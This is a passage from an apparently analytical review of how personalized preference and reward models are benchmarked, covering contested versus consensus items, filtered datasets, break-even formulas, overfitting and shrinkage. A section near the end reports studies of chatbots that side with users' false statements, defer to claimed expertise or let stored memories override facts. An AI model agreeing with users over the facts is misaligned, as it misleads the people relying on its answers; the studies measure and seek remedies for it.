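Several studies of real people sort items by how much raters disagree, but most of them test shared models. *Artificial Hivemind* found that reward models tracked average human ratings poorly on some of the most disputed examples, and that language models acting as judges showed a similar decline. The judges' scores correlated with the average rating at 0.31 over all examples and at between 0.10 and 0.30 on the most disputed ones. Some of the decline may be an artifact. When raters split, their average falls near the middle of the scale, so the disputed examples have similar averages and are harder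 for any model to rank.

People also often disagree about whether a comment is abusive. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) examined classifiers of offensive language on texts with different levels of agreement. Low-agreement texts were useful for training, and the study concludes that their labels were not random. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, which personalization needs in order to work. But the classifiers gave everyone the same answer, so the study can't show whether a personalized one would have gained more on those texts.

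*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual ratings of offensiveness. A model given only an annotator's race, social media use and opinions about toxic content did about as well as one given full demographic information. The study used its predictions to flag comments where the targeted group would disagree with the majority. Such comments may leave little headroom for personalization if few raters belong to the targeted group, but they may still matter a great deal.

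The widest survey of personalized predictions, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, sorts raters instead of items. It covers 46 sets of ratings, including several of hate speech and online abuse, and finds that predictions are less accurate for people who often disagree with others. It scores each rater's disagreement as the share of other raters who gave the same text a different rating, averaged over the texts that person rated.

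That finding is compatible with the claim that gains concentrate where people disagree, because accuracy and gain are different quantities. On Personal-LLM, the user who agreed least with the majority was still the hardest to predict after personalization, at 57 percent accuracy, but had gained 22 points over the shared model. Raters who often dissent can have both the lowest accuracy and the largest gains. An analysis of prediction errors alone can't detect those gains, because it doesn't subtract the errors of a shared model.

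### Datasets that could support a better test

Separating contested from consensus items in real preference data requires several votes on each item and a record of who cast them. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of whether different groups of annotators prefer different AI models, reports that few preference datasets have both. An attempt to use HelpSteer2 for the study failed because the release has neither.

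One study used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Its main analysis used the 27.6 percent of pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, because neither group's verdict needed a tie-breaking rule. The crowdworkers and the experts often reached opposite verdicts, yet their votes ranked the six AI models in the dataset identically, so the ranking alone did not show the disagreement over individual items.

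A pair on which both crowdworkers chose one response and both experts chose the other is a good candidate for a contested item, since two careless votes are more likely to differ than to match. Knowing whether a user was an expert might be enough to predict such votes. MultiPref could therefore be used to test personalized models on real people, if enough annotators each judged enough pairs to train and evaluate a model. Its main limitation would be that each pair has only four votes, so leaving out the tested annotator's vote leaves three to classify the pair as contested or consensus.

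## What benchmarks made only of contested items measure

Several benchmarks for personalized models leave out the items on which users agree. Personalization can't help much on those items, so including them dilutes the result and makes a test more expensive. The people who build these benchmarks rarely have several votes per item, so they have identified contested items in other ways, using simulated users with opposite tastes, disagreement among language models, and lists of one person's criteria. A high score means something different under each method.

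### Simulated users with opposite choices

Poddar and colleagues introduced two such datasets in 2024. One of them, Pets, is a toy dataset in which two groups of simulated users rank four animals. Both groups put birds first and rabbits last, but they disagree about whether dogs or cats come second. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each animal, and each item pairs two sentences about different animals. Of the six possible pairings, only dogs against cats is contested. The researchers tested models on the full set and on a "divergent" set that contains only dog-and-cat pairs.

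UltraFeedback-P is closer to real use. It is built from UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 pairs of chatbot responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about only one of these scores. UF-P-2 has two users, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest one. It excludes every pair on which the two agree or have no clear preference, which leaves about 4,000 pairs, or 6 percent. UF-P-4 has one user for each score and excludes only the pairs on which all four agree, along with each user's ties, which leaves about 7,500 pairs.

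The table gives the results for models based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Test set | Shared model | Personalized model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% | +5.1 |
| Pets, contested pairs only | 63.3% | 100% | +36.7 |
| UF-P-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | +24.9 |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | +8.0 |

On Pets, the same method with the same users produces a gain of 5 points when the test includes the five pairings that everyone agrees about, and 37 points when it leaves them out. The shared model does better than chance on the contested pairs because, according to the paper, the dataset is imbalanced and the model fits the larger group.

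The two users in UF-P-2 choose opposite responses on every pair. A shared model makes the same prediction for both users, so it is always right for one and wrong for the other. It therefore scores about 50 percent however good it is.

Researchers still test on this data. Choi and colleagues used a modified version in 2025, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues used UF-P-2 in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) to study models that read a user's past comparisons in their prompt. Two models scored 48.4 and 49.6 percent on their own training data without those comparisons, and 97.1 and 99.8 percent with them.

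Wang and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned what the users liked. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the past comparisons and counted how many of the originally correct predictions changed. On UF-P-2, reversing every label for a helpfulness user produces the honesty user, so a model that understood the history would reverse all its predictions. On average across the settings tested, 14 percent changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on other clues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked. A good score on a benchmark without consensus items therefore doesn't guarantee that the model understood the users' preferences.

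Filtering also makes users' histories unusually informative. For each test pair in UF-P-2, the method of Poddar and colleagues received eight of the user's other choices from a fixed pool of 100 pairs. Every pair in the pool is contested, so in principle a single choice is enough to identify the user. Real histories contain many choices that almost anyone would make. If a tenth of a user's choices were on contested items, eight past choices would include none of these 43 percent of the time, and the model would have no way to distinguish that user from others.

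The method of Poddar and colleagues gained 24.9 points on the original UF-P-2 but only 0.4 points on contested pairs in the mixed test by Choi and colleagues. Uninformative choices may be one reason for the gap, but the underlying language model and the way of sampling histories also differed.

### Real chats filtered by language models

PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, uses real people's choices, with one vote per pair. The researchers filtered the pairs in three steps:

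| Pairs remaining after each step | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 | 68,371 |
| Keep users with at least five comparisons | 10,092 | 52,580 |
| Keep pairs that GPT-4o-mini rates as suitable for personalization | 3,927 | 26,663 |
| Drop pairs on which five model judges all agree | 1,338 | 16,705 |

For the second filter, GPT-4o-mini judged whether reasonable people could disagree about how to answer. The researchers labeled 100 examples themselves, and tuning the prompt raised the model's accuracy on such examples from 77 to 83 percent. For the last filter, five language models each judged every pair in both orders.

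Ryan and colleagues then compared personalized models with an ordinary shared model they had fine-tuned on the same two sources. The table shows results for models with eight billion parameters. A persona is a short description of the user that a language model writes from the user's past choices.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three existing personalized methods | 56.7% | 58.2% |
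| Shared model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Shared model retrained with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Shared model retrained with personas and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The shared model beat the best existing personalized method by 6 points on PRISM and by nearly 12 on Chatbot Arena, even though the test was designed to favor personalization. But the comparison isn't fair. The shared models don't need a user's history, so they trained on unfiltered data, with 43,532 comparisons from PRISM and 23,025 from Chatbot Arena. The filtered Chatbot Arena data has only 23 training users. The existing methods might have lost mainly because they had less training data.

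The last two rows of the table are a better test of personalization, since those models also trained on the unfiltered data. Adding information about the user changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, within the margins of error of about 5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Some training comparisons had no persona because many users had too little data, but the result still resembles the near-zero gains that Eldagla and colleagues found for real people.

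### Whether model disagreement stands for human disagreement

The shared model's accuracy also shows that the filters didn't select evenly split items. A shared model's accuracy can't exceed the average size of the majority. The 70-billion-parameter shared model was right on 71.5 percent of the Chatbot Arena pairs, so the minority on those pairs averages at most about 28 percent of users, give or take 5 points. Some of those minority choices must be slips, so personalization has even less to predict.

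One reason is that the final filter is weak. Ryan and colleagues describe the remaining pairs as ones with high disagreement, but the filter keeps a pair if even one model dissents. Suppose that everyone prefers the same response and that each of five judges independently picks it 90 percent of the time. The judges would be unanimous on 59 percent of such items, so the filter would keep the other 41 percent. If the judges chose at random on contested items, it would keep 94 percent of those. Filtering would then raise the share of contested items in a dataset from 20 to 36 percent, so most of the remaining items would still be consensus items.

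The real figure could be lower, because language models don't choose at random on items that divide people. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model judge declared a winner about as often on pairs that divided people as on the others. The final filter removed the request "Name films like the video game Factorio" from PersonalRewardBench. People could easily disagree about the answers, but five models that learned similar ideas of a good answer might agree.

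The filter can also keep pairs for the wrong reason. A judge that always picks the first response will reverse its choice when the order is swapped, and such biases matter most when the responses are nearly equal. The filter is therefore likely to keep near-ties, although people choose between them almost at random.

Comparing a personalized judge with one of the judges that did the filtering can also exaggerate the gain from personalization. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five filtering judges, and it was also the model that gained 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena in the earlier example. When the other four judges agreed with the user's choice, the pair was kept only if Llama disagreed. Llama is therefore wrong on every remaining pair of this kind, so changing its prompt can only raise its accuracy on them. The reverse happens where the other four were wrong, but that should be less common because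 the judges are right more often than not. Part of the gain from adding user information could therefore have come from simply changing the prompt. Giving Llama another user's history would show how much.

Checking the filter directly would require new panels to judge a few hundred kept pairs and a few hundred dropped ones. If the dropped pairs divided people about as often as the kept ones, model disagreement would be useless as a substitute for human disagreement.

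### One person's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench*, published in April 2026, has almost the same name but a different design. It contains 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the list and another to avoid satisfying it. The correct prediction is always the one written to satisfy the list.

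If only personal taste separated the two responses, a model that knew nothing about the user would be right half the time. The strongest such models reach 70 to 75 percent. The paper's explanation is that personal criteria overlap with general ones, and one of its examples supports this. A person who asked about a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with their supervisor. The chosen response encourages a conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one discusses technical matters. Most people with that problem would probably prefer the first response.

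The rejected responses are also somewhat worse overall. Human annotators rated all the responses from 1 to 5, and in every subject area the rejected ones scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A shared model could detect a consistent difference of this size, although the paper describes the two sets as equal in general quality.

Writing style is a less likely explanation. A classifier that used only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "but" could identify the chosen response up to 65 percent of the time. But when another language model paraphrased every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so those models apparently didn't depend much on style.

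P-SOUPS ensures that its items are contested by pairing responses that suit opposing tastes, but the items in *Personalized RewardBench* may not be contested at all. The rejected response is written to avoid one person's criteria, not to satisfy anyone else's, so perhaps nobody would choose it. If so, the person's criteria would still contain useful information about the question, but a perfect shared model could use the same information to predict the same winner for everyone, and the headroom would be zero. The dataset can't settle this because it records only the preference of the person who asked, but asking five other people to choose between the two responses would.

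The paper argues that its benchmark is nevertheless useful because it predicts how well a reward model will improve a chatbot's answers. It ranks six reward models by their benchmark accuracy, then uses each one to pick the best of 16 answers or to train a small chatbot. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for PersonalRewardBench. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The language model that graded the answers used the same personal criteria, so damage to qualities outside those criteria would have gone unnoticed.

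### What filtering gains and what it hides

Removing consensus items makes a test more sensitive. In the earlier example with 300 contested and 700 consensus comparisons, the personalized model gained 12 points on contested items, but its overall gain of 2.2 points was barely distinguishable from zero. About 74 contested comparisons would establish the 12-point gain as firmly as all 1,000 comparisons established the 2.2-point gain. This matters for research on new methods, where most ideas produce small improvements that many tests are too small to detect.

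Filtering out consensus items can also keep gains in the shared part of the model from being mistaken for personalization. The 3-point gain on Community Alignment came almost entirely from the shared part. This can't happen on UF-P-2, where both sides of each item are equally represented, so improving the shared part leaves accuracy at 50 percent. On items that split 70–30, a better shared model can still raise the score by predicting the majority's choice more often.

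A test made only of contested items can't detect a loss of accuracy on consensus items. On Pets, a model that put each user's favorite of dogs and cats above every other animal, and otherwise ranked the animals correctly, would score 100 percent on the divergent set. It would score only 83 percent on the full set, because it would get one of the six pairings wrong by ranking that favorite above birds. A shared model that always predicted dogs over cats and got the other five pairings right would do better on the full set, scoring 92 percent if the groups were equally large.

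Poddar and colleagues did check that their method performs no worse than a shared model when there is nothing to personalize. When both were trained on the choices of a single simulated user, their method scored 77.2 percent and the shared model 77.0 percent. But a model trained on one user can't learn how users differ, so this test can't detect the error of the imaginary model above, which has learned that users differ about dogs and cats and applies that difference too widely. Detecting that error requires a population that disagrees about some items and agrees about others.

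Consensus items are often more useful than contested ones for estimating the overall gain among real users. Suppose that 10 percent of real comparisons are contested and that the two models behave as in the example. For a fixed number of comparisons, the estimate would be most precise if about 80 percent of them used consensus items. Each consensus comparison provides less information, but consensus items count nine times as much in the total.

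### Reweighting to real use

The earlier identity for the headline gain also predicts the gain in real use, where the mix of items may be different. Let s be the contested share of real comparisons, G the gain on contested items and L the consensus loss, written as a positive number:

expected gain = s · G − (1 − s) · L

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share, the proportion of contested items above which personalization improves overall accuracy:

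break-even share = L / (G + L)

In the example, G is 12 and L is 2, so the break-even share is 2/14, or 14.3 percent. The next table gives the expected gain for four models that all gain 12 points on contested items but differ in how much they lose on consensus items.

| Contested share | No consensus loss | Loss of 1 point | Loss of 2 points | Loss of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (contested-only test) | +12.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
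| 30% | +3.6 | +2.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 20% | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 10% | +1.2 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Break-even share | – | 7.7% | 14.3% | 25.0% |

All four models would tie on a leaderboard made only of contested items, although one of them always helps and another helps only once a quarter of all items are contested.

Because the consensus loss is usually small, the break-even share is hard to estimate precisely. In the example, the sampling error of both gains gives the share a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 28 percent, even if every comparison is independent.

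For a benchmark with no consensus items, L is unknown, but the formula can be turned around to find the largest loss that would leave personalization worthwhile:

largest tolerable loss = s · G / (1 − s)

The filter kept 6 percent of UltraFeedback. If users disagreed on that same share of responses, a loss of more than about 1.7 points on the other 94 percent would outweigh the 24.9-point gain on UF-P-2. Poddar and colleagues report no accuracy for the pairs they removed, so their results don't show whether the loss is smaller than that.

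### How much of real use is contested

The calculation needs the contested share of the items a model will handle in practice, and that share varies widely across existing datasets. The next table applies the example's +12 and −2 points to several of these datasets. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 shares come from *Diverging Preferences*. For Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the share is the number of pairs that passed Ryan and colleagues' second and third filters, divided by the number of pairs from users with at least five comparisons.

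| Source and definition of "contested" | Share | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, strong preferences on both sides | 11% | −0.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, after model filters | 13% | −0.1 |
| HelpSteer2, strong preferences on both sides | 15% | +0.1 |
| HelpSteer2, any clear disagreement | 24% | +1.4 |
| PRISM, after model filters | 32% | +2.4 |
| MultiPref, any clear disagreement | 39% | +3.5 |

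Estimates of the contested share fall on both sides of the break-even share, and for MultiPref, changing only the definition of a contested item changes whether personalization helps or hurts. The share and the gains have to be measured with the same definition. Under a strict definition, the consensus items also include mild disagreements, on which a personalized model may gain a little, so its loss on consensus items would look smaller.

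None of these figures measures everyday use directly. MultiPref's deliberately provocative prompts and PRISM's focus on values and controversial subjects probably produce more disagreement than ordinary conversations do. Ryan and colleagues point out that many people visit Chatbot Arena to test models, and that its most popular subjects are software errors and questions about AI. With small panels, some annotators' mistakes also count as disagreement. When a company trains a chatbot, it compares several answers from one model. These are usually more alike than answers from two different chatbots, so users may have less to disagree about.

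A company can estimate the share of contested items in its own product by asking a panel of users to judge a random, unfiltered sample of real comparisons. If the panel could correctly classify every item as contested or consensus, 200 comparisons would be enough to measure a share near 10 percent to within about 4 points. Small panels make classification errors, so the company would need repeat votes or a larger panel on part of the sample to correct for them.

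The formula also assumes that each stratum's gain will be the same in practice as on the benchmark, which is doubtful when the benchmark gave the model unusually informative histories. If a user's real history contains little information about the choices that divide people, the gain on contested items will be smaller than on the benchmark, and the break-even share will be higher.

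## How personalized models lose accuracy where people agree

A personalized model loses accuracy on a consensus item when it wrongly predicts that a user will reject the response nearly everyone prefers. The size of this loss sets the break-even share, so developers need to know what causes it. A model may overfit a handful of comparisons, mistake a shared preference for one person's taste, or train only on items that divide people. It may also learn to favor responses that agree with the user over responses that are true.

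### Overfitting a few comparisons

Let m be the shared model's margin on a consensus item, meaning how far it scores the better response above the other one. A personalized model adds an adjustment for the user to that margin. Suppose the user has ordinary tastes, so the right adjustment is zero, but the model has to estimate it from a few noisy choices. If the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the prediction flips whenever the adjustment falls below −m:

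probability of a flip = Φ(−m/s)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. As in the earlier noise model, each flip lowers expected accuracy by 2q − 1.

| Size of s | Predictions that flip | Accuracy lost if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of m | 0.003% | None |
| Half of m | 2.3% | 1.8 points |
| Three quarters of m | 9.1% | 7.3 points |
| Equal to m | 15.9% | 12.7 points |
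| Twice m | 30.9% | 24.7 points |

The figures in the table apply when the shared model is right on every consensus item. Where it is wrong, the same random error sometimes corrects it. If the shared model favors the better response on 90 percent of consensus items, with similar margins on the other 10 percent, the net loss in accuracy is 80 percent of the figure in the table.

The size of s grows with the number of features the model learns and shrinks with the number of choices it learns from. Suppose k independent features, such as length or formality, describe a user's taste, and the two responses in a typical pair differ by one unit on each. With n comparisons and no regularization, s is at least about 2√(k/n). At that minimum, ten features and 40 comparisons give an s of 1, and 15.9 percent of predictions flip on an item with a margin of 1. With 160 comparisons, s is 0.5 and 2.3 percent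 flip. With 15 comparisons, which is near the high end of what benchmarks supply, s is 1.6 and 27 percent flip.

A margin of 1 is realistic for an item on which people agree, even though a 95–5 vote corresponds to an ideal margin of 2.9, because trained models are much less certain than that. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels and tested it on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On average, the model gave the response it favored a 79 percent chance of winning, compared with 67 percent when they trained on every individual vote. These probabilities correspond to margins of about 1.3 and 0.7. If s is 0.7, the flip rate is 3 percent at the larger margin and 16 percent at the smaller one. Training on all the votes keeps minority choices in the data, but it can also make consensus predictions easier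 to flip.

Estimating the flip rate from the average margin can also greatly understate it. Suppose s is 1 and the margin is 3 on half of the consensus items and 0.5 on the other half. The average margin is 1.75, and if every item had that margin, the flip rate would be 4 percent. The actual rate is 15.5 percent, and nearly all of the flips are on the items with the smaller margin.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) compared personalized and shared models on users with different amounts of data. On PRISM, 139 new users had an average of 14.5 comparisons each, which had to cover both adaptation and testing. The better of two shared models predicted 77.9 percent of their choices. Seven personalized models scored between 52.8 and 74.3 percent, and the lowest-scoring one trained a small separate network for each user. On TL;DR, where new users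 had 100 comparisons each, four of six personalized models beat the better shared model by 3 to 13 points.

Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the two datasets differ in more than the number of comparisons. The second shared model on PRISM scored 62.1 percent, so five of the seven personalized models would have seemed to work if Rezk and colleagues had used it as their only baseline. They also did not sort the items by agreement, so their results can't show how much of the shortfall came from consensus items.

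### General quality mistaken for personal taste

Fitting a personalized model more carefully won't help if it infers the wrong preference from a user's choices. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 65 percent of the time because it is usually more complete, and nobody cares about length for its own sake. About 17 percent of users would still choose the longer answer at least seven times out of eight. A personalized model could easily infer that these users like long answers, and then predict that they will choose a padded answer over a clear one.

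The personalized model could avoid part of this error by giving weight only to choices that the shared model fails to predict. If most people chose the longer answer for the same reason, the choice provides almost no information about this user. Chance runs of seven or eight would still make the user appear to have a slight preference.

Language models make similar errors when they write descriptions of users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues examined the traits that annotators had marked as uncertain. Many generalized too far, 20.3 percent had no support in the conversation, and 16.1 percent confused the content of a task with facts about the user. For instance, the model inferred from a request for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. When five language models decided which traits mattered for a new request,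 they picked 20 to 40 percent more traits than people did. A dubious trait can therefore influence items to which it doesn't apply, as when Model Q, in the earlier example, extended Priya's taste for short answers to her bread recipe.

Zhang and colleagues removed many of these errors by checking and revising the traits. They trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments, and it caught about 93 percent of the problematic traits, although about 40 percent of the traits it flagged were sound. The language model then revised the flagged traits. In a trial with 250 traits, the share that people accepted rose from 58 percent to more than 90 percent.

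People also seem to like replies less when a chatbot uses more of what it knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared replies that drew on their stored memories with replies that didn't. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the chatbot to use the memories.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Preferred the reply with memories | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
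|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The screening favored pairs in which the memories had changed the reply substantially, so the effect on ordinary replies is probably smaller. But the participants judged replies built on their own memories, so the effect is hard to attribute to an invented user profile.

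### Training only on contested pairs

Some developers train on the same filtered data that they use for testing. A model that never sees a consensus pair can learn a false pattern even when the data has no errors. For example, UF-P-2 includes only pairs on which its helpfulness user and its honesty user disagree, so the more helpful response is always the less honest one.

A model can't learn from these pairs alone whether the helpfulness user likes helpfulness or dislikes honesty. Suppose it scores responses with a weighted sum of helpfulness and honesty, starts with zero weight on both, and is trained on pairs in which the two vary by similar amounts. It will give them equal and opposite weights, so it will rank responses by helpfulness minus honesty. The table applies that rule to four invented pairs.

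| Pair | A's lead in helpfulness | A's lead in honesty | Helpfulness user picks | Helpfulness minus honesty | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | +2 | −1 | A | +3 | A |
| Contested | −1 | +2 | B | −3 | B |
| Consensus | +2 | +1 | A | +1 | A |
| Consensus | +1 | +2 | A | −1 | B |

The model is right on every contested pair. On consensus pairs, where one response is better in both respects, it is wrong whenever that response's lead in honesty is larger than its lead in the other respect. If the two leads have the same distribution, this happens half the time, so the model would score 100 percent on a benchmark of only contested pairs and 50 percent on the consensus pairs it leaves out.

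A real language model's accuracy wouldn't fall that far, because the model learned much about honesty and helpfulness before being trained on any of these choices. In this example, putting the consensus pairs back into the training data would solve the problem completely, because they show what the two users have in common, even though they contain no information about how the users differ.

### The personalization tax

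Dong and colleagues tested whether personalization damages a model's existing abilities, an effect they call the personalization tax. They took a reward model that others had trained to recognize safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices. They then scored the copies on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

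The largest drop in the paper's results table is 20 points, on ordinary chat, for models trained on P-SOUPS. Safety fell by 10 points and reasoning by 7, although the paper's headline result is a decline of up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning. The losses were smaller on Personal-LLM, and models trained on TL;DR showed no loss.

Fine-tuning a neural network on new data often makes it worse at old tasks, whether or not the new data come from one person. Dong and colleagues trained the necessary control, a shared model fine-tuned on the same data, and report its results in their appendix. The next table shows the change in points from the starting model, which scored 92 on safety, 84 on reasoning, 96 on chat and 60 on a harder set of chat items.

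| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Shared | −22 | −26 | −31 | −11 |
| P-SOUPS | Separate per user | −10 | −7 | −20 | −2 |
| Personal-LLM | Shared | −9 | −9 | −5 | −13 |
| Personal-LLM | Separate per user | −4 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| TL;DR | Shared | −5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| TL;DR | Separate per user | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

The shared model lost more accuracy than the separate models in every category on all three datasets. This is evidence that fine-tuning on these choices does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that personalization is the cause. The contradictory labels are a likely cause. P-SOUPS gives a shared model almost nothing consistent to learn, yet training on it still lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 26 points.

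The comparison may favor the separate models, though, because each was trained on only one user's share of the data and so may have changed less from its starting point. A fairer control would train the shared model on the same number of preference comparisons, and for the same number of steps, as one separate model.

A second difficulty is that RewardBench doesn't measure consensus loss, because its builders decided which responses are better and none of the users in the experiment judged them. A simulated P-SOUPS user who likes brief, simple answers might prefer some of the chat responses that RewardBench counts as worse, in which case the model's changed prediction would be correct. This explanation is less plausible for safety and reasoning.

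Personal-LLM allows a better test because its simulated users are reward models. Researchers could easily have all eight score every RewardBench pair and keep only the pairs on which they agree. If a personalized model were less accurate on these pairs than a shared model fine-tuned on the same choices, the difference would be consensus loss.

### Agreeing with the user instead of the facts

The best evidence of harm on items with one right answer comes from chatbots that receive information about the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot sides with the user at the expense of accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalization, distinguishes three behaviors: accepting a user's false statements, endorsing the user's exaggerated values, and confirming memories the system never stored. The false statements are the closest to a consensus item, because values can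 be contested.

Even a harmless preference can lower factual accuracy. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) added a user preference, such as a liking for concise answers, to each multiple-choice question from three public tests and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. The share was 5 percent for GPT-4.1, 11.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 26 percent for Mistral-7B, a small open model. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity sometimes made the model skip a step.

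These percentages overstate the fall in accuracy because they count only the answers that got worse. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, losing 5 percent of its correct answers means losing four. If the preference also corrected two of the 20 wrong answers, accuracy would fall by only two points. Some answers would also change if the researchers asked the same question again.

A user memory that contains a mistake can lower a model's accuracy on factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) puts a natural-sounding user memory that points to a wrong answer before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 56.1 percent of the questions correctly without the memory and 40.2 percent with it. *PersistBench* (2026), which also tests stored memories, identifies a related failure in which a model defers to a user who claims expertise, even when the user's earlier opinions were clearly wrong.

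Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closest to measuring a loss on consensus items. They used 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas from a dataset whose creators had excluded controversial norms, so people largely agree about the right action. For each item, a language model wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. The researchers gave the chatbot the whole conversation, or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it, and then asked the question. GPT-5.2 gave these results:

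| Information about the user | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |

Accuracy on the moral dilemmas fell about 5 points with the full conversation and another 34 with the notes from Mem0, which averaged only 47 tokens. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the damage to the extraction step, which keeps the user's claims and drops the assistant's corrections. In a variant where the assistant criticized the misconception, sycophancy with Mem0 barely changed (43.7 to 42.1 percent), but it fell to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the criticism. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or summarizing the whole history, also reduced sycophancy.

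The design is deliberately a bad case, since every conversation contains a mistake about the question that follows. Annotators also found the moral conversations less realistic than real chats. When the user's belief was right, the memories corrected 72 to 87 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers to the dilemmas. But a model that is right 95 percent of the time has few errors to correct. If that rate applies to GPT-5.2 with Mem0, the memories would do more harm than good once users were wrong on about one question in ten.

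Giving a model more of a user's history seems to make it less accurate on factual questions. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for 500 users, with equal numbers of personal questions, which require the user's history, and factual questions, which don't. Three open models, each given the history in four ways, answered only 9 to 40 percent of the factual questions correctly, and their accuracy fell as they were given more of the history. When the researchers removed the history's influence from questions that looked risky, accuracy rose to about 80 percent in most settings. Small models rarely do that well on questions that require combining several facts, which suggests that the benchmark favors questions the models could already answer. Its results are therefore better for comparing remedies than for estimating how often histories mislead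 a chatbot in practice.

None of these studies tested a preference model, but the same risk applies to such models because some users choose answers that agree with them. A model that correctly predicts such a choice counts as wrong only when scored against the checked answer. If it wrongly predicts such a choice, it makes an ordinary error on a consensus item.

### Shrinking the adjustment

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to multiply each user's adjustment by a factor between 0 and 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the true adjustments vary between users with standard deviation τ, and the errors in estimating them have standard deviation s, the factor that makes the estimates most accurate is

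shrinkage factor = τ² / (τ² + s²)

When true differences are as large as the errors, the factor is one half. Halving the adjustment on a consensus item whose margin equals s reduces the flip rate from 15.9 to 2.3 percent. The next table shows the effect of halving on other items when s is 1. The last two columns give the chance that the model predicts the response the user truly prefers.

| Item | Shared margin | User's true adjustment | Full adjustment | Halved adjustment |
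|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus item, user agrees with the majority | 1 | 0 | 84% | 98% |
| Even split | 0 | 2 in either direction | 98% | 98% |
| 70–30 split, user is in the minority | 0.85 | 2 against the majority | 88% | 62% |
| 98–2 split, user is in the minority | 3.9 | 5 against the majority | 87% | 0.3% |

Shrinkage doesn't reduce accuracy on evenly split items, because the shared margin is zero and half an adjustment points the same way as a whole one. Developers therefore can't use a benchmark made only of such items to decide how much to shrink, since every factor gives the same accuracy. On items with a clear majority, shrinkage does reduce accuracy for users in the minority. To choose a factor well, researchers need to try several on validation data and record the gain on contested items and the loss on consensus items for each.

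Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) proposed a training method with a related aim. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the model learns an embedding for each user along with one for a generic user, and every comparison contributes to both:

loss = α × (penalty with the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × (penalty with the generic embedding)

The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The generic part makes the model learn preferences that hold across users, so the individual embeddings tend to encode less of them. It also provides a prediction for someone with no history. But the formula doesn't penalize a user's prediction for being far from the generic one, so it doesn't replace shrinkage.

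This method did best on average in Dong and colleagues' comparison, but for the user who disagreed most with the others, it was right only 57 percent of the time, against 71 percent for a separate model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of α, because the two methods differ in other ways. The tests on RewardBench did not include this method, so it is unknown whether the generic part protects a model's other abilities. Researchers could find out by training it with several values of α and scoring contested and consensus items separately.

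### Personalizing only where people disagree

A developer could also use the personalized prediction on items likely to divide people and the shared prediction on the rest. If the developer knew exactly which items were contested, this rule would keep all of the gain on those items and avoid all of the loss on consensus items. In practice, the developer would have to predict which items are contested, and the best predictor of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Diverging Preferences* had an AUROC of 0.65.

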